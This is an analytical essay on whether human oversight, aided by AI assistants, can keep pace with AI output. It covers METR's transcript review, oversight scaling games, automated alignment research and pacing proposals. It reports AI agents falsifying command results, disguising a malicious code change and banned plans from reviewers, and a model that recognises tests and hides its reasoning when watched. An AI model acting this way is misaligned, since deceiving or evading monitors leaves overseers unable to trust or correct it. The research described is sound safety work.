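Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Even at one million tokens each, a transcript would take one person about 50 hours to read, and the full set would take more than 30 working years. The researchers delegated the vast majority of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. About 5% of the agents in the attack also ran Sol, so Sol was reading records of its own copies.

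Sol searched every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people or tampering with records, and rated the importance of each example. Other Sol agents read the top-rated examples and a random selection, then wrote summaries. The researchers read many messages and parts of many transcripts themselves. Sol had usually picked out those parts, but the researchers also read some randomly chosen passages.

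The researchers' firmest checks were on questions whose answers didn't depend on Sol's judgment. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so an agent estimated them from moments when the attacking agents had looked up the time. When the researchers hid some of the known times and predicted them from the rest, the median error was 12 seconds. OpenAI then supplied 20 exact times from its own records, and the estimates were accurate to within a few minutes. The method worked less well where known times were sparse, and one estimate was about nine hours off.

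They also tested whether they had the right transcripts by having an agent look for the writers of 100 randomly chosen messages. The agent found the exact action behind 93 and identified a writer for six more. A person can confirm a match by opening the transcript, so it matters little who found it. A failed search is less informative. In an earlier search of a smaller set, METR traced only 3 of 15 messages about the attack to their writers, and a more detailed search by OpenAI later traced 6.

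Sol sometimes missed important problems. An early sweep for deception did not detect that agents had falsified the recorded results of their own commands. A later sweep aimed at tampering led to the discovery of at least 96 such cases. Another agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the researchers didn't notice for some time.

Questions of interpretation were harder to check. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an attacking agent hid a malicious code change behind a harmless description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers asked a second Sol agent to review the case, it showed the same bias and made the account worse, replying that the first Sol agent might have overstated the problem because the other attacking agents had approved the change.

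METR saw no evidence that Sol had lied, but it couldn't rule out lying and wasn't confident it would have noticed. It also thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of Sol's errors, though nobody could have done the work by hand in the time available. Sol's count of messages and order of events therefore deserve more confidence than its impression of how deceptive the agents were. To estimate what Sol tends to leave out, a person would have to read a few randomly chosen transcripts from start to finish without its summaries, which takes about 50 hours per million tokens.

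## Whether oversight capacity grows along with the AI it oversees

With GPT-5.6 Sol doing most of the reading, three investigators got through records that would have taken one person more than thirty years to read. Future agents will presumably leave far more records, but investigators will also have a better assistant than Sol. Optimists expect assistants to improve about as fast as the systems they check, because both come from the same research and are often the same model. A system that writes better code should also read code better, and Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote better critiques of their own work.

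Sceptics accept that assistants are improving but think the work is becoming harder to judge even faster. AI systems produce more of it every month, the remaining flaws are subtler, and a more capable system has more ways to hide a flaw if it has a reason to.

### Two growth rates

A simple model shows what the two sides disagree about. Let *H* be the hours people spend on review. Let *M*, the assistance multiplier, be the number of items a person with an assistant can judge in the time an unaided person needs for one, when both catch the same share of flaws. Let *V* be the number of items that arrive and *D* the hours an unaided person needs to judge one of them to that standard. The share of the work that people can oversee is then

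coverage = (H × M) / (V × D).

Most published speed-ups are not values of *M*, because nobody held the share of flaws caught constant. In the METR investigation, for example, three people worked eight-hour days for six days, or about 144 hours in total, on records that would have taken at least 65,000 hours to read. That looks like a multiplier of about 450, but Sol made errors, so the multiplier at a careful reader's standard was lower by an unknown amount. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the team spent roughly $400,000 on AI use and had to ask OpenAI to raise its limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

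Suppose a reviewer has 40 hours a week to review 40 items that take an hour each, so coverage starts at 100%. Output then doubles every four months, while *H* and *D* stay the same.

| Months | Items per week | Items judged if M doubles every 4 months | Items judged if M doubles every 8 months | Coverage in the slower case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 100% |
| 4 | 80 | 80 | 57 | 71% |
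| 8 | 160 | 160 | 80 | 50% |
| 12 | 320 | 320 | 113 | 35% |
| 24 | 2,560 | 2,560 | 320 | 12.5% |

In the slower case, the reviewer properly judges eight times as many items after two years as at the start but leaves 2,240 items a week unjudged, so both optimists and sceptics could cite this case as evidence.

The table's four-month doubling time for output is shorter than the roughly eight months implied by Anthropic's figures for merged code. If output doubled every eight months, the slower assistant would keep up. But the table also assumes that items never get harder. If output doubles every four months and the time an unaided person needs per item doubles every year, the total workload doubles every three months. Even the faster assistant then falls behind, and coverage halves each year.

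An assistant that starts out strong delays the point at which output overtakes oversight capacity. Under Naito's formula, which assumes a single improvement, output overtakes a tenfold multiplier in about 13 months. If the multiplier also doubles every eight months, this takes about 27 months.

### Overseers and escape artists

Nobody has measured these growth rates directly. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied the related question of how fast an AI's skills at overseeing and at evading oversight each rise with its general ability. They had language models play games in which a Guard tries to catch or stop a Houdini, with every model playing both roles against the others.

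They scored the players with Elo ratings, the system that chess uses. If the Guard's rating is E_G and the Houdini's is E_H, the Guard's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

Equally rated players each win half the time. A Guard rated 200 Elo points below its opponent wins 24% of games, and one rated 400 points below wins about 9%.

Each model had one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini. Engels and colleagues measured a model's general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. They expected skill at any game to stay flat until a model is able enough to play, rise in a straight line as general ability increases, and level off once the model plays perfectly. A counting game fitted this pattern. Players take turns adding between one and four to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins, so a player who always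 leaves the total at 1, 6, 11 or 16 cannot lose. Once models were able enough to discover this strategy, extra ability stopped helping.

The slope of the rising part matters most for oversight. If it is 1, a model that gains 100 points of general ability also gains 100 points in the game. The table gives the results for the four oversight games, including the Guard's estimated chance of success against a system 400 points above it in general ability.

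| Game | What the Guard must do | Guard's skill as ability rises | Houdini's skill as ability rises | Guard's success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify one hidden killer | Rises faster | Rises | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot malicious behaviour hidden in a program | Nearly flat | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
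| Wargames | Stop a fictional company's AI from escaping | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

The success rates look bad for oversight. Even the 51.7% for Debate is hardly better than guessing, since a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. The slopes are more encouraging, because in three of the games the Guard gains more from extra ability than the Houdini does. If the fitted lines are right and the Guard stays 400 points behind, its chances in those games improve as both sides advance.

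The exception is Backdoor Code, the game most like code review. But Engels and colleagues found that more capable Houdinis were only more likely to write a backdoor that worked without breaking the rest of the program, not better at hiding it. Today's models can presumably write working backdoors reliably, so this advantage may already have run out.

### Oversight in steps

Engels and colleagues also worked out whether a chain of overseers does better than a single one. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Smaller gaps in strength make each step easier for the overseer, but every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

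Suppose the target is 800 points above the trusted model in general ability, both slopes are 1, and a Guard has a 400-point lead over a Houdini of equal general ability. With one step, the Guard is 400 points behind and wins 9% of the time. With two steps, the Guard has an even chance in each contest and a 25% chance of winning both. With four steps, it has a 76% chance of winning each contest and a 33% chance of winning all four. A fifth step lowers the overall chance slightly. Nesting more than triples the chance of success, but oversight still fails two times in three.

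Nesting does not help if the game gives overseers no lead. With a 400-point gap, overseers then have a 9% chance of success in one step and about 6% (24% × 24%) in two 200-point steps. The rates in the table already assume the best number of steps for each game.

Developers would also have to succeed again with each new generation of models. If oversight had a 10% chance of failing with each generation, failures were permanent, and a new generation arrived every four months, the chance of still being in control would fall below half after a little over two years.

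### Testing the assumptions

All the players were AI systems, so the games measure how well an assistant might do rather than how much a person with an assistant could oversee. The general ability ratings come from people's votes for answers they liked, so they may partly reflect taste, as Engels and colleagues admit. The models are also well behind today's.

Some of the percentages depend on extending the fitted lines far past the models tested. In Backdoor Code, the strongest Houdinis did not clearly beat even the weakest Guards more than half the time, so the 10% estimate must come mainly from this extrapolation. The 400-point figures are best read as worked examples of the method.

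Several assumptions probably make oversight look more successful than it would be. Multiplying the chances of success at each step treats the steps as independent, although models often share errors. The calculation also assumes that a Guard that wins a game has made the next model trustworthy, which is much harder than catching it once. And Engels and colleagues told the Houdinis to deceive, so the games don't show how a model would behave if it had learned to deceive in training and practised it.

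In Wargames, one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, narrated every game and decided whether the AI had escaped. More capable Houdinis did not escape more often, but perhaps only because this narrator could not tell a clever plan from an ordinary one. Debate assumes that the two debaters really oppose each other, but advanced systems might cooperate to mislead the judge.

### Agents that fix alignment failures

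In the April 2026 post *Automated Alignment Researchers*, Anthropic asked whether models that already help build their successors could also speed up alignment research. An August study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gives the best evidence so far that they can. In it, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 ten alignment failures to fix in small open models. The failures included deception, agreeing with whatever the user believes, and obeying disguised harmful requests.

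Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, received the model's scores on several benchmarks and tried again. For all ten failures, the best method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had not seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

Twenty-eight people with at least a year's experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose methods, and together submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, while the people closed 20%.

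The comparison gives the agents an advantage, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents could repeatedly try an idea, see its score and improve it, while the people could not. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 attempts, so luck inflates it. The difference in cost, about $4 an hour for an agent and $150 for a person, is harder to dismiss.

People did little of the checking once the agents had started. Beforehand, they inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each candidate benchmark. During the runs, a separate program scored each trained model on data the agents could not reach, and a copy of Opus 4.8 read the agents' code for forbidden shortcuts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then held test conversations with the trained models and graded them. Every AI in this chain was a Claude model, so the checkers may share blind spots with the agents.

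After the runs, another AI monitor searched the agents' records for cheating, and Opus 4.8 confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had rerun a method, hoping to get a better score by chance. Eight had tried to disguise a banned plan from the reviewer. None of the winning methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from this cheating. But the 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor caught, and they note that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

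The check on side effects had too few test questions to detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points in scores for following instructions. All ten winning methods passed, though all ten scores fell, and five fell by 9.5 to 12 points.

Another test resembles a single step of nested oversight. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data to fix an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that audit, so the 65% is probably somewhat inflated.

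The multiplier on human effort is already large for failures that a benchmark can score, but Chen and colleagues do not claim the same for research that is hard to judge. They also worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability, because the most important failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, in which case testing each fix would take far longer than half an hour.

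### Reasoning that monitors cannot see

People overseeing a reasoning model can often examine its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts, as well as its output. A second AI can search this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitoring the chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, warned that monitorability, the extent to which observers can follow a model's reasoning and actions, might be fragile and could decline as systems grow.

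OpenAI researchers also tested whether models could control their chains of thought in ways that would defeat a monitor. This control increased with model size but decreased with longer reasoning and with more training after the initial stage. The researchers concluded that such control was unlikely to be a major risk at the time.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, made that conclusion look out of date. OpenAI reported in the model's system card, the safety document released with it, that chain-of-thought monitoring worked much less well for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra could do more without writing out any reasoning, and had more control over what it did write. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), conceded that the company could rely less and less on such monitoring, although this was still its main approach.

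In the growth model, losing visible reasoning raises *D*, the time an unaided person needs to judge one item. It may also lower *M*, because even a better assistant cannot read reasoning that the AI never wrote down. Overseers would lose one of their best sources of evidence, though an assistant could still study the AI's actions or internal workings.

Safety testing has become harder too. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that a test that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to recognise as artificial. OpenAI's tests are still somewhat informative, since models that did better on one of them also tended to behave better in real use. When Anthropic reviewed cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, it found that its pre-release audits had not warned of such severe misalignment. It has since added tests for the behaviour, which will help with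 failures of a kind it has already seen.

### Pachocki's forecast

On November 22, Pachocki (2026) published previously private OpenAI figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* to show how fast the company's models were improving. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token of a text. Its logarithm is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a log-perplexity of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 37%, and 0.76 means about 47%.

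GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw major new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity, and a model at about 0.76 began to resolve open mathematical problems. Pachocki expects more such abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the scores. The score fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the earlier rate but less than five months at the recent one, which leaves little time to design tests for abilities that nobody has predicted.

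Perplexity is an imperfect measure of what overseers face. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that it hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though training models to reason produced large gains in that period. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the sudden bend in the curve is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), Pachocki himself lists several weaknesses, including that developers' scores are hard to compare because they use different data. Perplexity also doesn't measure how many outputs people must review.

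The progress that OpenAI measures may still affect how hard models are to review. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a forum post by draganover (2026), presents evidence that models with better perplexity can do more without visible reasoning. If so, this progress is also making chains of thought less useful for monitoring. The evidence is a correlation, and other changes could contribute. Astra, for instance, reportedly passes its input through the same layers repeatedly, which would let it do more work that doesn't appear in its chain of thought.

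Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki expects overseers to fall behind. He thinks current methods of auditing alignment will degrade further, and that models will get better at noticing when someone is testing them. He also thinks AI could rapidly produce many advances in the initial stage of training as soon as 2027. He thinks AI will probably help with alignment and monitoring too, but not enough to match that acceleration. He therefore wants developers to agree not to cross certain limits until monitoring reaches a specific milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring.

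This is a forecast by someone who can see unpublished results, and it runs against his company's commercial interest in moving fast. But he gives a growth rate only for capability. Paul Christiano, a co-author of the 2018 proposals for debate and iterated amplification, is also worried. In an interview summarised in Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he said that risk assessment and governance are probably "not mature enough to notice when things are starting to go off the rails".

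### The part that stays human

An assistant speeds up only some of the work in a review. Suppose an unaided review takes 60 minutes, of which 58 go on finding and checking facts and 2 on deciding whether to accept the result. If the assistant makes the 58 minutes *k* times faster, the multiplier is

M = 60 / (58/k + 2).

A tenfold speed-up gives a multiplier of about 7.7, and no speed-up can raise it above 30. An overall multiplier that started at 1 and doubled every four months would reach 30 in about 20 months. After two years in the earlier table, 2,560 items arrive each week, which leaves one reviewer less than a minute for each.

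Part of the work left for people is deciding what matters. Chen and colleagues found that their agents did about as well when they chose their own research direction as when they started from a person's idea. But people chose the ten failures and approved the benchmarks, and an agent that optimised for only one benchmark did not produce a method that worked more widely. Agents cannot work on a failure that nobody has thought to measure. An assistant can suggest what to measure, but somebody still has to judge whether the suggestions are right.

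OpenAI says "society must answer" how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. AI could set out the options and their likely effects, but if it also made the choice, people would no longer be overseeing it on that question. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that many people share his opposition to handing the future over to AI, but he expects very strong pressure to do so once superintelligence exists.

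Accepting responsibility is also hard to speed up. A company can accept legal liability for any number of code changes, as an insurer does for thousands of drivers it has never met, and that may seem enough to someone who would accept tested reliability in place of understanding. But an engineer who has to tell a hospital why a dismissed employee could still open its files needs to know what they approved and why, and an assistant that reads faster doesn't give them that knowledge.

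A company can reduce the number of decisions people make by having each one cover more. For example, an engineer could set a rule that every change to permission checks gets a full review, and leave the other changes to an assistant with a measured miss rate. The engineer has to know in advance which changes are dangerous. In the file-sharing example, that meant knowing that hospitals need to remove a person's access at once.

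## What each position implies for a development pace tied to human oversight

A company could decide, or a government could require, that AI development go no faster than people can oversee it. Whether that would slow development depends on what counts as oversight. In 2024, scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety agreed that no AI system should copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance", as quoted by Bodkin and colleagues. An engineer who spends six minutes on each code change can explicitly approve 400 changes a week. If approval requires understanding each change, the same engineer might manage 40.

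People who think AI assistance adds real oversight capacity would count assisted reviews, so the limit on development pace would rise as assistants improve. People who think assistance only moves trust to the assistant would count only what reviewers can judge without it, and many software teams are probably past that limit already. People who accept tested reliability in place of understanding would tie the pace to measured error rates, and might not need a reviewer for each item.

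### One reviewer under three counting rules

Suppose a company may release only the work its reviewers have overseen, and its coding agents produce 400 changes a week for each reviewer. As in the earlier example, a reviewer working alone takes an hour per change and catches 80% of serious flaws. The table shows how many changes per reviewer the company could release each week under three rules, with an assistant that flags either 70% or 90% of flaws.

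| What counts as overseen | Assistant flags 70% | Assistant flags 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Every completed review | 400 | 400 |
| Reviews that catch 80% of seeded errors | 69 | 400 |
| Changes the reviewer can explain unaided | 40 | 40 |

The figure of 69 changes is based on slower review. With the weaker assistant, a reviewer who confirms 95% of its correct flags catches 66.5% of all flaws. To reach 80%, the reviewer must also find 45% of the flaws the assistant missed. Reviewers find 5% of these missed flaws in six minutes. If that share rises steadily to 80% at one hour, they need about 35 minutes per change to reach 45%. The figure of 40 changes is based on the assumption that an hour is enough to understand a change, which is a guess.

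The gap widens as output grows. If the agents are producing 800 changes a week eight months later, the company can still meet the first rule by cutting each review to three minutes. Under the third rule, each reviewer still covers 40 changes a week, so the company must either have twenty times as many reviewers or hold back 95% of the changes.

The second rule may also stop limiting the pace of development. A reviewer who accepts every flag from the better assistant without thinking catches 90% of flaws, compared with 86% for one who considers each flag and sometimes dismisses a real one. The first reviewer sends back more work that has no flaws but still passes the test, and so would an automatic process with no reviewer. That is acceptable to someone who wants only tested reliability, but someone who wants the limit to reflect human oversight would have to seed errors that the assistant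 is known to miss. In this example, a six-minute review would find only 5% of those errors.

### Waiting periods and compute limits

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a co-author of the 2018 paper on debate, wants companies to improve their models more slowly so that "risk prevention has time to keep up" (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, September 12, 2026). He thinks that an extra year or two, if companies spent it on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He proposes starting with evaluators inside each company, then coordinating among companies in democratic countries, and then coordinating with governments such as China's. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he would use the time to improve operations, alignment, testing, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside models).

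*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 30, 2026) sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Amodei still rejects a full pause. The speed limit would stop a company from using a significantly more capable model to improve future models for the first 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that the company has also delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

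A wait helps people test a new model before it begins to shape its successors, but it does little to reduce the amount of work they don't understand. During a 14-day wait, the reviewer has 80 working hours, enough to understand 80 changes at an hour each. If older models keep producing 400 changes a week, 800 more arrive in that time.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates how long these measures would delay AI progress, using a model from his organisation, the AI Futures Project. A 60-to-90-day wait from January 2027, applied to every improved model, would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four, if Anthropic kept it up throughout. The six-week training delay would delay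 dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. All of these figures are medians of very wide ranges.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August, had proposed a longer lag, under which companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. This would also delay when a model could sabotage research or shape its successor's goals. An alternative would require companies to use, for example, 70% of their computing power for serving customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Because the safety research would be published, a company that used it to advance capabilities would be sharing the results with its rivals.

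Neither proposal requires anyone to understand what the remaining 5%, or the nine-month-old models, produce. But a lag could help overseers if it exempted monitoring, as the AI Futures Project would prefer. They could then use the newest model to check research done by older ones, rather than using one model for both. However, people have had the least time to test the newest model, so the circularity objection would still apply.

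### Thresholds that require tested safeguards

Other proposals make progress conditional on evidence of safety. Under Amodei's checkpoint idea, as NDTV Profit describes it, a developer whose model reached a certain capability level would need evidence of specific safety properties before developing the model further or deploying it. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, would define pacing as an "if-then" policy. If automated AI research crossed a threshold linked to severe risk, the government would encourage companies to move resources from that research to other uses, such as applying existing AI.

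OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on superintelligence relative to people on the same day Amodei published his second essay. They would require developers to show sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. They think perplexity, used with other evaluations, is the most promising way to define the thresholds, and that the first condition should concern monitorability. They do not say what level of perplexity would trigger that condition or how to test for monitorability.

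Altman and Brockman's argument for limits relies on human understanding, but their first condition might not. Suppose an AI monitor catches 95% of the misbehaviour that testers plant in a model's records. Someone who accepts tested reliability could call the model monitorable, while someone who requires understanding would also ask whether a person could follow the records. They would also let the limits change as human capabilities grow, but they don't explain whether those include the capabilities of people working with AI assistants. If so, the limits on AI would rise each time AI improved.

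OpenAI's latest released model might fail a demanding test. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time that safety testers were testing it. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it.

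The AI Futures Project thinks the best option in principle is to limit estimated risk. Outside assessors would estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would keep it below, say, 1% a month. The project concedes that this is enormously high compared with American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. It also expects companies to press assessors for favourable estimates. In December, Lifland argued against using such assessments to set the pace for now, and preferred capping the computing power companies use for AI research.

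Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, is closer to the optimists. thezvi's *Being Against Handoverism* describes Barak's hope that AI monitoring can keep people in control and keep well-aligned AI ahead of the rest. But Barak thinks the current path leads to a rapid loss of control. His plan would work only if something limited how fast AI advances, and he has no good method for choosing or enforcing that limit.

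### Stopping work that nobody can explain

Of these proposals, only comprehension audits would stop work because the people responsible for it don't understand it. Bodkin and colleagues contrast the audits with the September essay, the proposed lag and the compute caps, none of which requires evidence of understanding. The audits would apply the third counting rule only to a sample, so a company could still release more than its staff understand until an audit exposed the problem.

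The limit also depends on how much work auditors treat as one contribution. Suppose an engineer needs four hours to understand a contribution of 20 changes. They could cover 200 changes a week, five times the 40 in the table. That makes the rule easier to follow, but it also gives companies a reason to define contributions broadly and explain them in general terms.

Assistants could raise this limit too, if they helped people understand work faster. Bodkin and colleagues suggest using audits to check whether people who rely on scalable oversight methods still understand the important parts of what they build. A reviewer who used an assistant to understand each change in half an hour, then explained it unaided, would meet the strictest rule and cover 80 changes a week.

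### The cost of counting strictly

With the better assistant in the example, releasing 400 changes instead of 40 lets through about five additional serious flaws each week. Holding back the other 360 prevents those five but also blocks 324 sound changes. That is a poor trade if the flaws are minor display errors, but it could be a good one for code that trains the next model because, as Bodkin and colleagues point out, flaws that get into a trained model can be hard to detect and may require retraining.

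A strict rule would also discount checks that people can't do alone. It would give little weight to METR's findings about the Hugging Face attack because Sol did most of the reading, although the realistic alternative was to know much less about what the agents did. Slowing AI also delays its benefits, which IFP says include economic growth and new cures for diseases.

Companies that follow a strict rule may lose ground to those that don't. OpenAI says its September pause in training and evaluating its most capable models came at "a real competitive cost", and wants shared standards for this reason. Rodriguez notes that in 2025 OpenAI allowed itself to relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Bodkin and colleagues think rules imposed on all competing companies would be the strongest protection against any one of them weakening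 its audits.

Rules in one country leave foreign rivals free to continue. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. An American slowdown would therefore slow them too. ChinaTalk expects the United States to lose part of its lead, but probably not all of it, if it limits computing power or automated research.

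That estimate is less reassuring if the slowdown has to last. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and so probably requires an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate that agreement. Amodei objects to a pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

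### Meeting a loose rule by approving faster

If a rule counts only completed reviews, a company can satisfy it by making reviews shorter. The software company that doubled its output shows how easily this can happen, since its approvals without a written comment almost tripled. Nobody there had to break a rule, and a regulator counting approvals would have concluded that oversight was increasing.

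Seeded errors make this harder, but a company can game them too. Suppose a reviewer has to find at least 40 of 50 seeded errors. A reviewer who catches 68% of flaws on average would pass by luck about 4% of the time, while one who catches 86% would fail about 8% of the time. If the company repeated the test ten times and reported the best result, the weaker reviewer's chance of passing would rise to about 36%. The company could also choose errors its assistant is good at finding. An outside body would need to pick the errors, mix them into ordinary work and record every attempt.

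Other safeguards have similar weaknesses. thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* supports mandatory risk reports but doubts that anyone could write requirements that would be hard for a determined company to game. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research and is therefore exempt from the 14-day wait. It adds that Anthropic's stock-market filing of October 26 disclosed a training delay of more than a month before the November essay presented a delay as a safety measure.

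Limits on the speed of AI progress are especially hard to verify from outside. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares them with the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where other countries could not detect them from a distance. A data centre training an AI model's successor looks from outside like one answering users' questions.

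Embedded evaluators could see more because they would work inside the company. Anthropic has begun to work with them, although thezvi says that AI companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. An evaluator who sees only the approval log can confirm that a reviewer approved 400 changes in a week, but would have to question the reviewer to learn how many the reviewer understood.
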